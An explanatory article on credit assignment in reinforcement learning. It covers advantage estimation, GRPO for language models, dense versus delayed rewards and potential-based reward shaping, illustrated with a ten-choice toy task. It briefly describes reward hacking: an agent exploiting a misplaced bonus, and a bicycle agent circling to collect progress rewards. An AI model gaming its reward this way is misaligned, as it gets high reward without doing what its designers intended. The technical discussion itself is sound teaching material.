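# Credit assignment in reinforcement learning with dense, learned and AI-generated rewards

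## What credit assignment is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each of the agent's actions contributed to a later result. Marvin Minsky raised it in 1961. It remains hard because most tasks of interest take many steps, and the reward often comes only at the end, without showing which steps earned it. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that luck adds to the difficulty, because a good outcome earns the same reward whether it came from a good decision or from chance.

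A simple artificial task shows the difficulty. An agent makes ten choices in a row, each between two options, and picks at random every time. Only the third choice affects whether it succeeds. The right option there gives a 90% chance of success, and the wrong one gives a 10% chance. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the very end if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. It doesn't know these rules and has only a record of its ten choices and the final reward.

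### The basic quantities

At each step $t$, the agent is in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose actions, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. In the ten-choice task, that probability is one half for both options at every step. After each action, the agent receives a reward $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$, a single number that may be zero. An episode $\tau = (s_1, a_1, r_1, \dots, s_T, a_T, r_T)$ is one run from start to finish.

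The agent's aim is a high return, meaning the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward seven steps away, the distance from the third choice to the tenth, counts for a little under half. The ten-choice task has no discount ($\gamma = 1$), so a reward counts in full however late it arrives.

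The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it goes on with its present policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

At the start of the ten-choice task the value is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 until the third choice, after which it is either 0.9 or 0.1. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state:

$$A^\pi(s, a) = Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(s)$$

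Here $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards. The right option at the third choice has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, and the wrong one has an advantage of −0.4. Every option at the other nine choices has an advantage of zero.

The field has no agreed definition of credit, though the advantage is a common measure of it. Pignatelli and colleagues compare about ten measures. They also use a small maze, in which the first move alone decides the outcome, to show that an action can be optimal without deserving credit. After a good first move, every later move is optimal because nothing can go wrong, but none of them contributes to the outcome.

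An action's credit also depends on what the action is compared with. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, defines credit as the difference in expected reward between the action taken and a stated reference action, with the rules for everything that happens afterwards held fixed. The right third choice is correctly given a credit of 0.4 when compared with the policy's average behaviour, and 0.8 when compared with the wrong option.

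### The whole return, for every action

Policy gradient methods adjust the parameters $\theta$ of the policy network directly. They follow an estimate of the gradient

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction of parameter change that makes action $a_t$ more likely. The credit is $\Psi_t$. Its sign determines whether the action becomes more or less likely, and its size determines by how much. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) lists six quantities that can stand in for $\Psi_t$. The crudest is the return of the whole episode, which gives every action in it the same credit. One improvement is to count only the rewards that came after the action, since an action cannot affect earlier rewards.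 Another is to subtract a baseline, such as a typical return for the situation, so that actions in a worse-than-usual episode become less likely. Subtracting the baseline does not change the average gradient as long as the baseline does not depend on the action being credited.

In the ten-choice task, the natural baseline is 0.5. A successful episode then gives each of the ten choices a credit of +0.5, though only one contributed to the success, and a failed episode gives each choice −0.5.

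On average, this gives each choice the right credit. The seventh choice gets +0.5 in half of the episodes and −0.5 in the other half, whichever option the agent took, so its credit averages zero. The right option at the third choice gets +0.5 nine times in ten and −0.5 one time in ten, which averages +0.4, its advantage. But in any single episode the nine irrelevant choices receive credits as large as the one that matters, and this noise averages out only over many episodes. Schulman and colleagues note that the variance of the estimate grows with the horizon, because the effect of one action is mixed up with the effects of all the others. How much data it takes to average out the noise has to be measured for each task.

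### Learning values from one step to the next

Temporal-difference learning attacks the noise with a learned value function. Instead of waiting for the return, the algorithm corrects each value estimate from the estimate one step later:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far each correction goes, and $\delta_t$ is the temporal-difference error.

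Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* explains the idea with a drive home from work. On leaving the office, the driver expects the journey to take 30 minutes. Rain raises the estimate to 40, a clear run on the highway lowers it to 35, a slow truck on a narrow road raises it to 40 again, and the journey takes 43. A driver who learns from whole returns has to get home before moving every earlier estimate towards 43, whereas one who learns by temporal differences moves each estimate towards the next one. For example, the estimate of 35 on leaving the highway shifts towards 40 as soon as the truck appears.

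The error $\delta_t$ can serve as the credit for an action. If the value function is exact, the average error equals the action's advantage. In the ten-choice task with exact values, the right third choice raises the value from 0.5 to 0.9 and immediately receives a credit of +0.4, while the first two choices and the fourth to ninth receive zero. After a right third choice, the tenth receives +0.1 if the episode succeeds and −0.9 if it fails. This last credit reflects only luck, which must be assigned to some choice, and it averages zero because success is nine times as frequent as failure.

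The agent doesn't have exact values. Suppose its value function starts at 0.5 everywhere. The first episode then changes only the estimate just before the tenth choice, the next episode can change the one before the ninth, and the third choice gets no credit until the eighth episode at the earliest. A network that predicts values wrongly also assigns credit wrongly, and its errors are systematic. Schulman and colleagues consider this bias worse than variance, because more samples can overcome variance, but a biased estimate can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited data.

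### Mixing the two

Generalized advantage estimation, the method that Schulman and colleagues put forward, adds up the temporal-difference errors from the present step onwards and gives later ones less weight:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. At $\lambda = 0$, only the error of the present step remains. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate value estimates cancel, leaving the actual return from that step minus the estimated value of its state. Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 reduces noise but can add bias. Both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ shrink distant effects, but a discount below 1 biases the estimate even when the value function is perfect, while a $\lambda$ below 1 does so only when the value function is inaccurate. With this estimator, simulated two-legged and four-legged robots learned to run, and a two-legged one learned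 to get up off the floor. The two-legged tasks took simulated experience equivalent to one or two weeks of real time.

Worked out for the ten-choice task, in a successful episode where the agent took the right third option, the methods give these credits:

| Method | Choice 1 | Choice 3 | Choice 4 | Choice 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole return minus 0.5 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| One-step error, exact values | 0 | +0.40 | 0 | +0.10 |
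| Mixture, λ = 0.95, exact values | +0.42 | +0.47 | +0.07 | +0.10 |
| Mixture, λ = 0.95, values stuck at 0.5 | +0.32 | +0.35 | +0.37 | +0.50 |

With good value estimates, the mixture gives little credit to the choices after the decisive one. It still credits the first choice in this episode, but that credit cancels over many episodes because the first choice did not influence the third. In the bottom row, the value function has learned nothing, and the tenth choice receives the most credit only because it was closest to the reward. Pignatelli and colleagues describe this reliance on closeness in time as a common weakness. In their example, an agent picks up a key, wanders for hundreds of steps and then goes through the door to the goal. Methods that rely on closeness in time give the last steps of wandering more credit than picking up the key.

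### Language models as agents

These definitions apply fairly directly to a language model, which writes text one token (a word piece) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token added. If the task is a mathematics problem, the reward is 0 until the model finishes its answer. A checker then compares the final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

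Zhang puts a typical episode, meaning one solution, at about 500 tokens for school-level problems and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. Few researchers want to judge that many tokens one by one, so many methods group them into reasoning steps, each a line or a paragraph of argument, and estimate which step helped.

When a model browses, calls tools or edits code, its actions can also be counted in turns. In each turn the model writes a complete message or command, which counts as one action, and the environment responds. The state now includes things the model may not see, such as the contents of a file it has not opened, and the environment's reply is uncertain. In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode. The length of the credit assignment problem therefore depends heavily on whether one counts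 turns or tokens, and solving it means working out both which turn mattered and which tokens within that turn mattered.

### GRPO and uniform credit

A value function for a language model is expensive, since it is usually a second network about as large as the model itself. It is also hard to train, because only the last token carries a reward and the network has to make accurate predictions at all the others. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model for mathematics, gave both reasons for dropping it. Its replacement, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question, scores each, and uses the group as its own baseline:

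$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The right-hand side contains no $t$, so every token of answer $i$ receives the same advantage, whether it is part of the decisive insight or just a comma. GRPO then raises or lowers the probability of those tokens, with a limit on how far any one update can go and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

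*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the common version, in which the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In the ten-choice task, if four of eight attempts succeed, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so all ten choices in a successful attempt get +1 and all ten in a failed attempt get −1. If only one attempt in eight succeeds, its choices get about +2.6 each and those in the failed attempts get about −0.4. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the estimate. GRPO therefore relies on many attempts at each question. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), practitioners often run it with far more samples per prompt than older methods, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

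The original formula averages over the tokens of each answer, so a token in a 1,000-token answer carries a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer with the same advantage. This difference comes from the answers' lengths, not from which tokens helped.

Uniform credit has worked well enough to produce strong models. The 7-billion-parameter model in *DeepSeekMath* scored 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, beating every open model up to ten times its size in the paper's comparison. Zhang calls uniform credit a crude approximation that works for shorter episodes, and expects it to become less informative as episodes lengthen, because one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of sound actions after it. Comparing attempts in a group doesn't require uniform credit. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant in which a second model scores every reasoning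 step, and each token's credit comes from the scores of its own step and all later ones. The third step's score therefore affects the credit for tokens in the first three steps, but not for later tokens.

### Frequent, well-placed and correct

Discussions of dense rewards, those given at many or all steps, often conflate three properties: how often a reward arrives, whether it is given at the step responsible for it, and whether it is correct. Pignatelli and colleagues criticize one such confusion, between sparse and delayed rewards. When rewards are delayed, actions may constantly produce results that only arrive later, whereas when rewards are sparse, hardly any action affects the result.

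Giving rewards more often does not by itself make credit assignment easier. If the agent receives 0.1 after each of its ten choices, whatever it picks, it gets ten times as many rewards but no new information. A single reward given right after the correct third choice is as rare as the original reward, but it solves the problem.

Rewards can add up to the right total and still be placed on the wrong steps. Suppose the designer splits the final reward of 1 into ten equal parts and assigns one to each choice after the episode ends. The return is unchanged and every step now has a reward, but the seventh choice gets as much as the third. If the algorithm sums rewards from each action onwards, the first choice is credited with 1.0 and the third with only 0.8, so the credit is, if anything, worse than before, even though the reward is dense.

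A reward can also arrive immediately, on exactly the action that triggered it, and still be wrong. If the wrong option at the third choice earns a bonus of 1, it brings 1.1 on average against 0.9 for the right one, and an agent that learns to maximise its reward will fail nine times in ten. It will probably learn this quickly because the bonus is immediate. Reward hacking, in which an agent gains high reward without doing what the designer wanted, often starts from a reward of this kind.

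## Deciding whether delayed reward is what slows learning

A designer who adds step rewards assumes that delay is the reason learning is slow. Simple arithmetic shows how much delay can slow learning. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, and at each step the agent chooses between a good action, which adds 0.1 to the reward, and a bad one, which subtracts 0.1. Each step's reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent has to learn which action is good at step 40.

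If the agent receives only the final total, it has to detect the effect of one action under the noise of all 100 steps. The variances of independent noise add, so the total has a variance of about 100 and a standard deviation of about 10, compared with 1 for the reward of step 40 alone. The two actions differ by 0.2, and the agent needs roughly $400\sigma^2$ episodes for that difference to reach twice its standard error, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. That comes to 400 episodes with the step's own reward and 40,000 with the total.

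The agent can use the same episodes to learn about every step, so it doesn't need a separate 40,000 for each. For the action at step 40, counting only the rewards from that step onwards lowers the number to about 24,000. This doesn't help with the first step, where every reward still counts. Step rewards reduce the number of episodes by a factor of 100 because the episode has 100 steps, and with 1,000 steps the factor would be 1,000. The example favours step rewards because each action has its whole effect immediately. If the effect took 20 steps to show, the agent would have to add up 20 rewards, and the factor would fall from 100 to about 5.

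### A guess that stands in for the future

In most tasks the consequences of an action do run on, so an agent that stops counting early needs something to stand in for the later rewards. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use a heuristic $h(s)$, a guess at the return available from state $s$. A designer can write it by hand or fit it to old data. Their method changes the reward and the discount together:

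$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')], \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the future the agent still has to learn from experience. This is not the $\lambda$ in generalized advantage estimation. The weights that a discount $\gamma$ puts on successive rewards add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, a common measure of how many steps count. A discount of 0.99 gives 100 steps, while setting $\lambda = 0.9$ lowers the discount to $\lambda\gamma = 0.891$, which gives about 9. The agent then receives $0.099\,h(s')$ at each step to make up for the future rewards it no longer counts.

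If the guess $h$ equals the true optimal value $V^*$, an action is worth $r + (1-\lambda)\gamma V^*(s') + \lambda\gamma V^*(s')$ on average. This simplifies to $r + \gamma V^*(s')$, the same as in the original task, so the best action is the same for every $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$, the agent only has to look one step ahead to find it.

A wrong guess introduces bias. Cheng and colleagues split a learned policy's shortfall into regret, which comes from solving the reshaped task imperfectly, and bias, which comes from solving the reshaped task at all. A lower $\lambda$ makes the regret easier to reduce with limited data but leaves more room for bias. If $h$ differs from $V^*$ by at most $\epsilon$ in every state, ignoring any constant added to all states, then

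$$\text{bias} \le \frac{(1-\lambda\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon$$

With the numbers above, the limit is about $119\epsilon$. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so when the heuristic is off by 1, the limit is higher than any possible return and guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, and the size of the error often doesn't predict the damage well.

Cheng and colleagues show this with a row of ten cells. Moving left soon earns a reward of 0.1, while moving right first brings a penalty of 0.2, yet the best policy is always to move right. They tried two heuristics at $\lambda = 0.5$. The agent never found the best policy when the heuristic was the value function of a short-sighted policy, but it did when the heuristic was the value function of an agent that moves at random. Random movement earns even less than the short-sighted policy from the starting cell,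 but its values rise and fall along the row much as the true values do.

The method mostly worked on simulated robots. In one task, an arm received −1 at every step until it reached a target, and the heuristic came from the distance between hand and target. The standard algorithm did poorly, but adding the heuristic and the shorter horizon let it reach the best performance much faster. Among four tasks with denser rewards, the gain was minor for one robot, and another may have converged to a worse solution. The best setting for a hopping robot kept $\lambda$ near 0.95, and performance dropped when the researchers raised it above 0.98, which is good evidence that the shorter horizon contributed some of the gain. Lowering the discount without a heuristic brought no further gain. In the full method, $\lambda$ rises towards 1 during training, so the bias fades as the agent gathers experience.

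Adding the guess to the reward without lowering the discount doesn't shorten the horizon. Potential-based shaping, the classic way to add the guess, rewards the agent for the change in $h$ and leaves the discount unchanged. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, proved that when $h$ is the optimal value, the best action in any state earns zero on average and every other action earns a negative reward immediately, so the immediate reward is enough to judge an action. But an algorithm with a discount of 0.99 still adds up about 100 steps of rewards. In the robot experiments, potential-based shaping did worse than the original reward. Cheng and colleagues suggest this was partly because it also changed the scale of the rewards.

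### The effective horizon

Long episodes can still be easy to learn from. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) listed every state of 155 deterministic game environments and measured how much data two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, needed to find the best policy. With $A$ actions and $T$ steps, there are $A^T$ possible action sequences, and in the worst case an agent has to try about half of them.

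The effective horizon is defined using a simple algorithm. At the first step, the algorithm tries every sequence of the next $k$ actions $m$ times, playing randomly to the end of the episode each time, and averages the returns for each sequence. It keeps the first action of the best sequence and repeats the process at the next step. With $A$ possible actions and episodes of $T$ steps, this takes $T^2 A^k m = T^2 A^{\,k + \log_A m}$ steps of play. The effective horizon is the smallest exponent $k + \log_A m$ for which the algorithm finds the best policy at least half the time. For example, with two actions, $k = 1$ and $m = 8$ give an exponent of $1 + 3 = 4$.

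Three artificial tasks show what affects the effective horizon. In the first, a single sequence of actions earns a reward and all others earn nothing, and the effective horizon is about $T$, the worst possible value. In the second, every optimal action earns 1 immediately, and the effective horizon is close to 1, growing only with the logarithm of $T$. The third task pays the same rewards as the second but holds them all back until the end. Its effective horizon is no greater, because random play after a good first action still earns a higher total on average. By this measure, delay alone does little harm, and the single-sequence task is hard because almost every attempt earns nothing. But the tasks contain no random noise, which is what made delay harmful in the 100-step example, so the measure does not capture that effect.

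For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. The worst case would need about $10^{25}$ steps of play, but PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million. In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent could identify the best action in every state by looking one step ahead and assuming random play afterwards. PPO found the best policy within five million steps in 80 of these, but in only 15 of the other 51.

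The predicted and actual amounts of data had a rank correlation of 0.81 across the environments that PPO solved, and 0.74 for DQN. The best earlier measure had correlations of 0.69 and 0.58. The predictions were weaker for added shaping rewards, the case that matters most to a designer of step rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues added shaping rewards to 33 grid-world tasks, making 77 versions, and predicted how much each would speed up learning. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, and the earlier measure did better for DQN, at 0.70. A designer also can't calculate the effective horizon without a full table of the task's states, so in practice it is mostly useful as a way of thinking. It also leaves out generalization, an agent's ability to reuse in one state what it learned in a similar one.

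### When totals carry enough information

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that designers may not need to collect step-level feedback at all. They start from $N$ recorded episodes that show every state and action but only the total reward. The learner searches a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards, added up along each episode, best match the recorded totals. It then labels every step with the fitted rewards $\hat r$ and passes the data to any ordinary algorithm. For any policy, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in its estimated return is at most about

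$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

The coverage number $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often that policy reaches the state and takes the action to how often the policy that recorded the data does. In the 100-step example, nothing carries over from one step to the next, so if the recorded agent chose at random, $C$ is at most 2. Comparing whole episodes would give a ratio of up to $2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$. Before this proof, it seemed that the amount of data needed to learn from totals might depend on that larger ratio.

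The result is surprising because errors can cancel. A fitted reward function might overrate an early step by 0.5, underrate a later one by 0.5 and still match the total. The proof relies on different episodes passing through the same state. If many routes lead into a state and many lead out of it, errors before the state would have to cancel errors after it in every combination, which is possible only if the error on each side is nearly the same on every route. Frequently visited states therefore limit how much the errors can vary within each part of the episode.

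The guarantee requires data that a single policy collected in advance and that cover the states and actions that matter. The true reward function must also be among the candidates, and the state must contain everything relevant to what happens next. Jia and colleagues conclude that step-level and outcome feedback are statistically equivalent "up to polynomial factors in horizon".

Those polynomial factors can be large. For a fixed accuracy, the number of episodes in the bound grows with $T^3$, which is a million at 100 steps. The bound is an upper limit, so the number actually needed may be far lower, and the researchers leave tightening the bound to later work. The hundredfold penalty in the 100-step example is also a polynomial factor, $T$ to the first power, so the example is consistent with the theorem. A factor of 100 is modest in theoretical terms, but it matters to a team that can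 run only 1,000 robot trials. Supervised learning can carry a similar penalty. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) restates the result that, for deterministic prediction, the data needed can grow in proportion to sequence length if the learner doesn't see the intermediate steps, but doesn't grow with length if it does.

Language models also fit the assumptions poorly. Their state is the whole text up to that point, so different texts never lead to the same state. The final state contains the entire episode, so covering every state means covering every episode. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they apply their result to direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Their tighter bound helps in settings such as robotics, where different routes can lead to the same state.

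A step's true reward is also different from a judgement of whether the step was right. In the theorem, step-level feedback means each step's actual share of the total reward. If a mathematics problem is rewarded only at the end, those shares are zero until the last step, so step-level feedback is identical to the total and comparing the two is trivial. A teacher who marks line 4 as wrong provides a judgement of that step, which the shares do not contain. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) treats such marks as a separate kind of feedback, and notes that without them the only evidence about a step is how outcomes differ when the step is right and when it is wrong.

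So the theorem is better evidence against collecting step labels than against using step rewards, because the learner in the proof infers step rewards from the totals and uses them. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover an algorithm that gives every step the same credit.

When the agent collects its own data, how much delayed reward slows learning depends on the task. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that learns from outcomes with only about $T$ times as many episodes as a comparable method with step rewards, provided that a single data distribution can cover everything the candidate policies might do. They also construct two-step tasks whose rewards depend on $d$ unknown numbers. With a reward at each step, the number of episodes the agent needs grows roughly with $d^2$, but with only the total, it grows exponentially in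 $d$. Even the shortest delay can therefore slow learning severely if adding the rewards together hides the pattern that made them easy to learn.

Results in practice are also mixed. Zhang recounts that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 learned to write long chains of reasoning from rewards for correct final answers. In a video-editing experiment in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), step rewards brought a 45.4% relative gain on one type of task, but outcome rewards were competitive on the three shorter types.

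### When no attempt succeeds

All of this assumes that some attempts turn out better than others. Suppose a task requires 20 choices in sequence, each between two options, and gives a reward of 1 only if all 20 are right. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. With GRPO and 64 attempts per group, only about one group in 16,000 would contain a success, and the rest would produce no learning signal. Dividing the final reward among the steps more accurately wouldn't help those groups, because every attempt in them has a reward of zero. The agent first has to explore, which means trying enough different behaviour to come across a success. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes the Atari games Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall as classic examples of hard-exploration problems, which include tasks with rare rewards and tasks whose rewards lead the agent away from the goal.

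A reward for each correct choice would help greatly with the 20-choice task, because half of all first attempts would earn something at the first choice. But this reward adds information about what success looks like, and it mostly helps exploration. Pignatelli and colleagues note that researchers often separate exploration from credit assignment only by qualitative judgement. In their account, exploration has to produce the first success, and credit assignment then has to let the agent repeat it other than by chance.

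A designer can start testing for the difference by counting successes before training. If 300 attempts produce none, the true success rate is probably below 1%, and poor exploration is the first cause to suspect. Counting how many steps carry a reward is less useful because more frequent rewards don't necessarily make credit assignment easier, as *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues.

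If successes are rare, the designer can add some from demonstrations or replay the few the agent has found. If the agent then learns quickly, this suggests that it had too few successes to learn from. If it has plenty and still improves slowly, delayed reward is a more likely cause. The test doesn't fully separate the two causes, since Pignatelli and colleagues report that replaying successes more often also improves credit assignment.

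In a simulator, the designer can test for this by changing the timing of rewards and nothing else. One version of the task gives each reward when the agent earns it, and the other gives the same total at the end. Without discounting, every episode has the same return in both versions. If learning is much slower when the reward comes at the end, delay is the problem. If both versions fail, the designer should look for another cause. A simpler check is to collect more attempts before each update. Four times as many attempts halve the noise in the estimated credit, which should make progress visibly steadier if noise from later steps was the problem. If only one attempt in a million succeeds, though, four times as many will still usually include no successes.

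The algorithm may also have a general weakness. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has separate small tests for exploration and credit assignment. Its exploration tests include chains of increasing length, and an agent has 10,000 episodes to do clearly better than random play on each. An algorithm that fails on short chains will probably also fail to explore a larger task, however well the designer places the rewards.

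Popular remedies such as starting episodes close to the goal shorten the delay and also make success more likely, so an improvement doesn't show that delay was the problem. Most hand-written rewards for progress have the same two effects. In many tasks, rewards are delayed and successes are also rare. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, about one in 16 groups of 64 attempts contains a success, and the agent still has to work out which of its actions produced it.

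## Writing step rewards by hand without changing the best policy

Rewarding an agent for progress towards a distant goal can teach it something other than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected the reward whenever the circle brought it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

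Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a short row of positions. Each move earns −1, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal makes a step forward earn +2, while a step back still earns −1. Going forward and back then earns +1 each time, so without a discount, an agent that never reaches the goal can earn more than one that does. If a step back also loses 3, it earns −4, and going forward and back totals −2, the same as before the bonus was added.

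### A reward that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount $\gamma$ is the same as the task's. The potential can be any measure of progress, such as the negative distance to the goal, and some designers now get it from a vision-language model. For any potential, the same policies are optimal with and without the added reward.

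The proof is a matter of adding up. Over three steps, the added rewards come to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_3) - \gamma\Phi(s_2)] + [\gamma^3\Phi(s_4) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_3)]$$

The agent gains each intermediate potential on arriving in a state and loses the same amount on leaving it, so only $\gamma^3\Phi(s_4) - \Phi(s_1)$ remains. If the episode ends at $s_4$ and final states have a potential of zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_1)$, whatever the agent did in between. In a task that never ends, the discount shrinks the last term towards zero. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen notes that this preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

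The same sum applies from any later state. In state $s$, the added reward lowers both the expected return of every action and the value of the state by $\Phi(s)$, so each action's advantage is unchanged. The credit an action deserves therefore stays the same, though it may become easier or harder to estimate.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward may lead to a suboptimal policy unless the designer makes further assumptions about the task. The reason is easiest to see without a discount. Suppose two routes between the same two states bring different totals of added reward. If the task's true rewards slightly favour the route with the smaller total, the agent could take the other one. If all routes between any two states bring equal totals, the designer can use the total from some fixed state to each state as that state's potential, so the added reward has the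 required form.

This converse concerns guarantees that hold for every task. In a particular task, many other rewards are harmless. For example, a bonus of 0.1 for the right third choice in the ten-choice task does not have the potential form, because no later step subtracts it, but the right option remains the best. However, a designer who knows this bonus is harmless already knows which option is right. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that every non-trivial environment has some rewards that preserve the best policies but can't be written in the potential form.

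### The ten-choice task with a potential

A natural potential for the ten-choice task is the predicted chance of success under random play. It is 0.5 until the third choice, then 0.9 or 0.1, and 0 once the episode is over. With no discount, the agent receives these rewards, including the original reward of 1 for success:

| Third choice and outcome | Choices 1–2 | Choice 3 | Choices 4–9 | Choice 10 | Total |
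|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, success | 0 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Right, failure | 0 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, success | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Wrong, failure | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Each total is the old return minus the starting potential of 0.5. The rewards equal the temporal-difference errors of an agent with exact values, since $r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ is the error formula with $\Phi$ in place of $V$.

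How much this helps depends on the algorithm. Some algorithms credit each action with the sum of the rewards from that action onward. If the third choice was right and the attempt succeeds, such an algorithm now credits the fourth choice with 0.1 instead of 1. In general, the sum is $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$, so the potential acts as a baseline. GRPO in its usual form gains nothing, because the potential lowers the total reward of every attempt at a prompt by the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean cancels that change.

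The ideal potential is the optimal value $V^*$. Zou and colleagues' result, that the immediate reward is then enough to judge an action, follows because the average reward for action $a$ in state $s$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[r + \gamma V^*(s')] - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ and playing optimally afterwards, which falls short of $V^*(s)$ unless $a$ is a best action. In the ten-choice task, an optimal agent succeeds nine times in ten, so $V^*$ is 0.9 until the third choice. The right option there earns 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and the wrong one earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

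A designer who knew $V^*$ would have little need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is a guess at $V^*$. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues made their guess for a grid where each step gives a reward of $-1$ and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random one. Their potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for failed moves. In a harder version, the agent had to pick up four flags in order before going to the goal, which makes five legs. The potential there was minus the estimated length of the whole journey, multiplied by the share still to go. An agent that has finished two legs counts as halfway through the third, so it has half the journey left.

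### A head start for the value estimates

Potential-based shaping turns out to do the same as starting with better guesses. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved this for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns $Q(s,a)$ and corrects one entry after each step by a fraction of the error

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

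Imagine two learners that go through the same experiences. Learner A receives the shaping reward and starts with a table $Q_0(s,a)$. Learner B receives no shaping reward, but its table starts at $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$. At the first step, B's error contains an extra $\gamma\Phi(s')$ from its estimate for the next state and an extra $-\Phi(s)$ from its estimate for the current one. These add up to the shaping reward that A receives, so both learners correct their tables by the same amount. B's table is still higher by exactly $\Phi$, and the same argument applies at every later step. Because this difference is the same for all actions in a state, the two learners also choose actions the same way if they choose by the differences between estimates, as almost all common rules do.

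If a task is small enough to store its values in a table, the designer can therefore set the table's initial values to the potential instead of changing the reward. Making a neural network's initial outputs match a chosen function is harder, so the shaping reward is more useful in that case.

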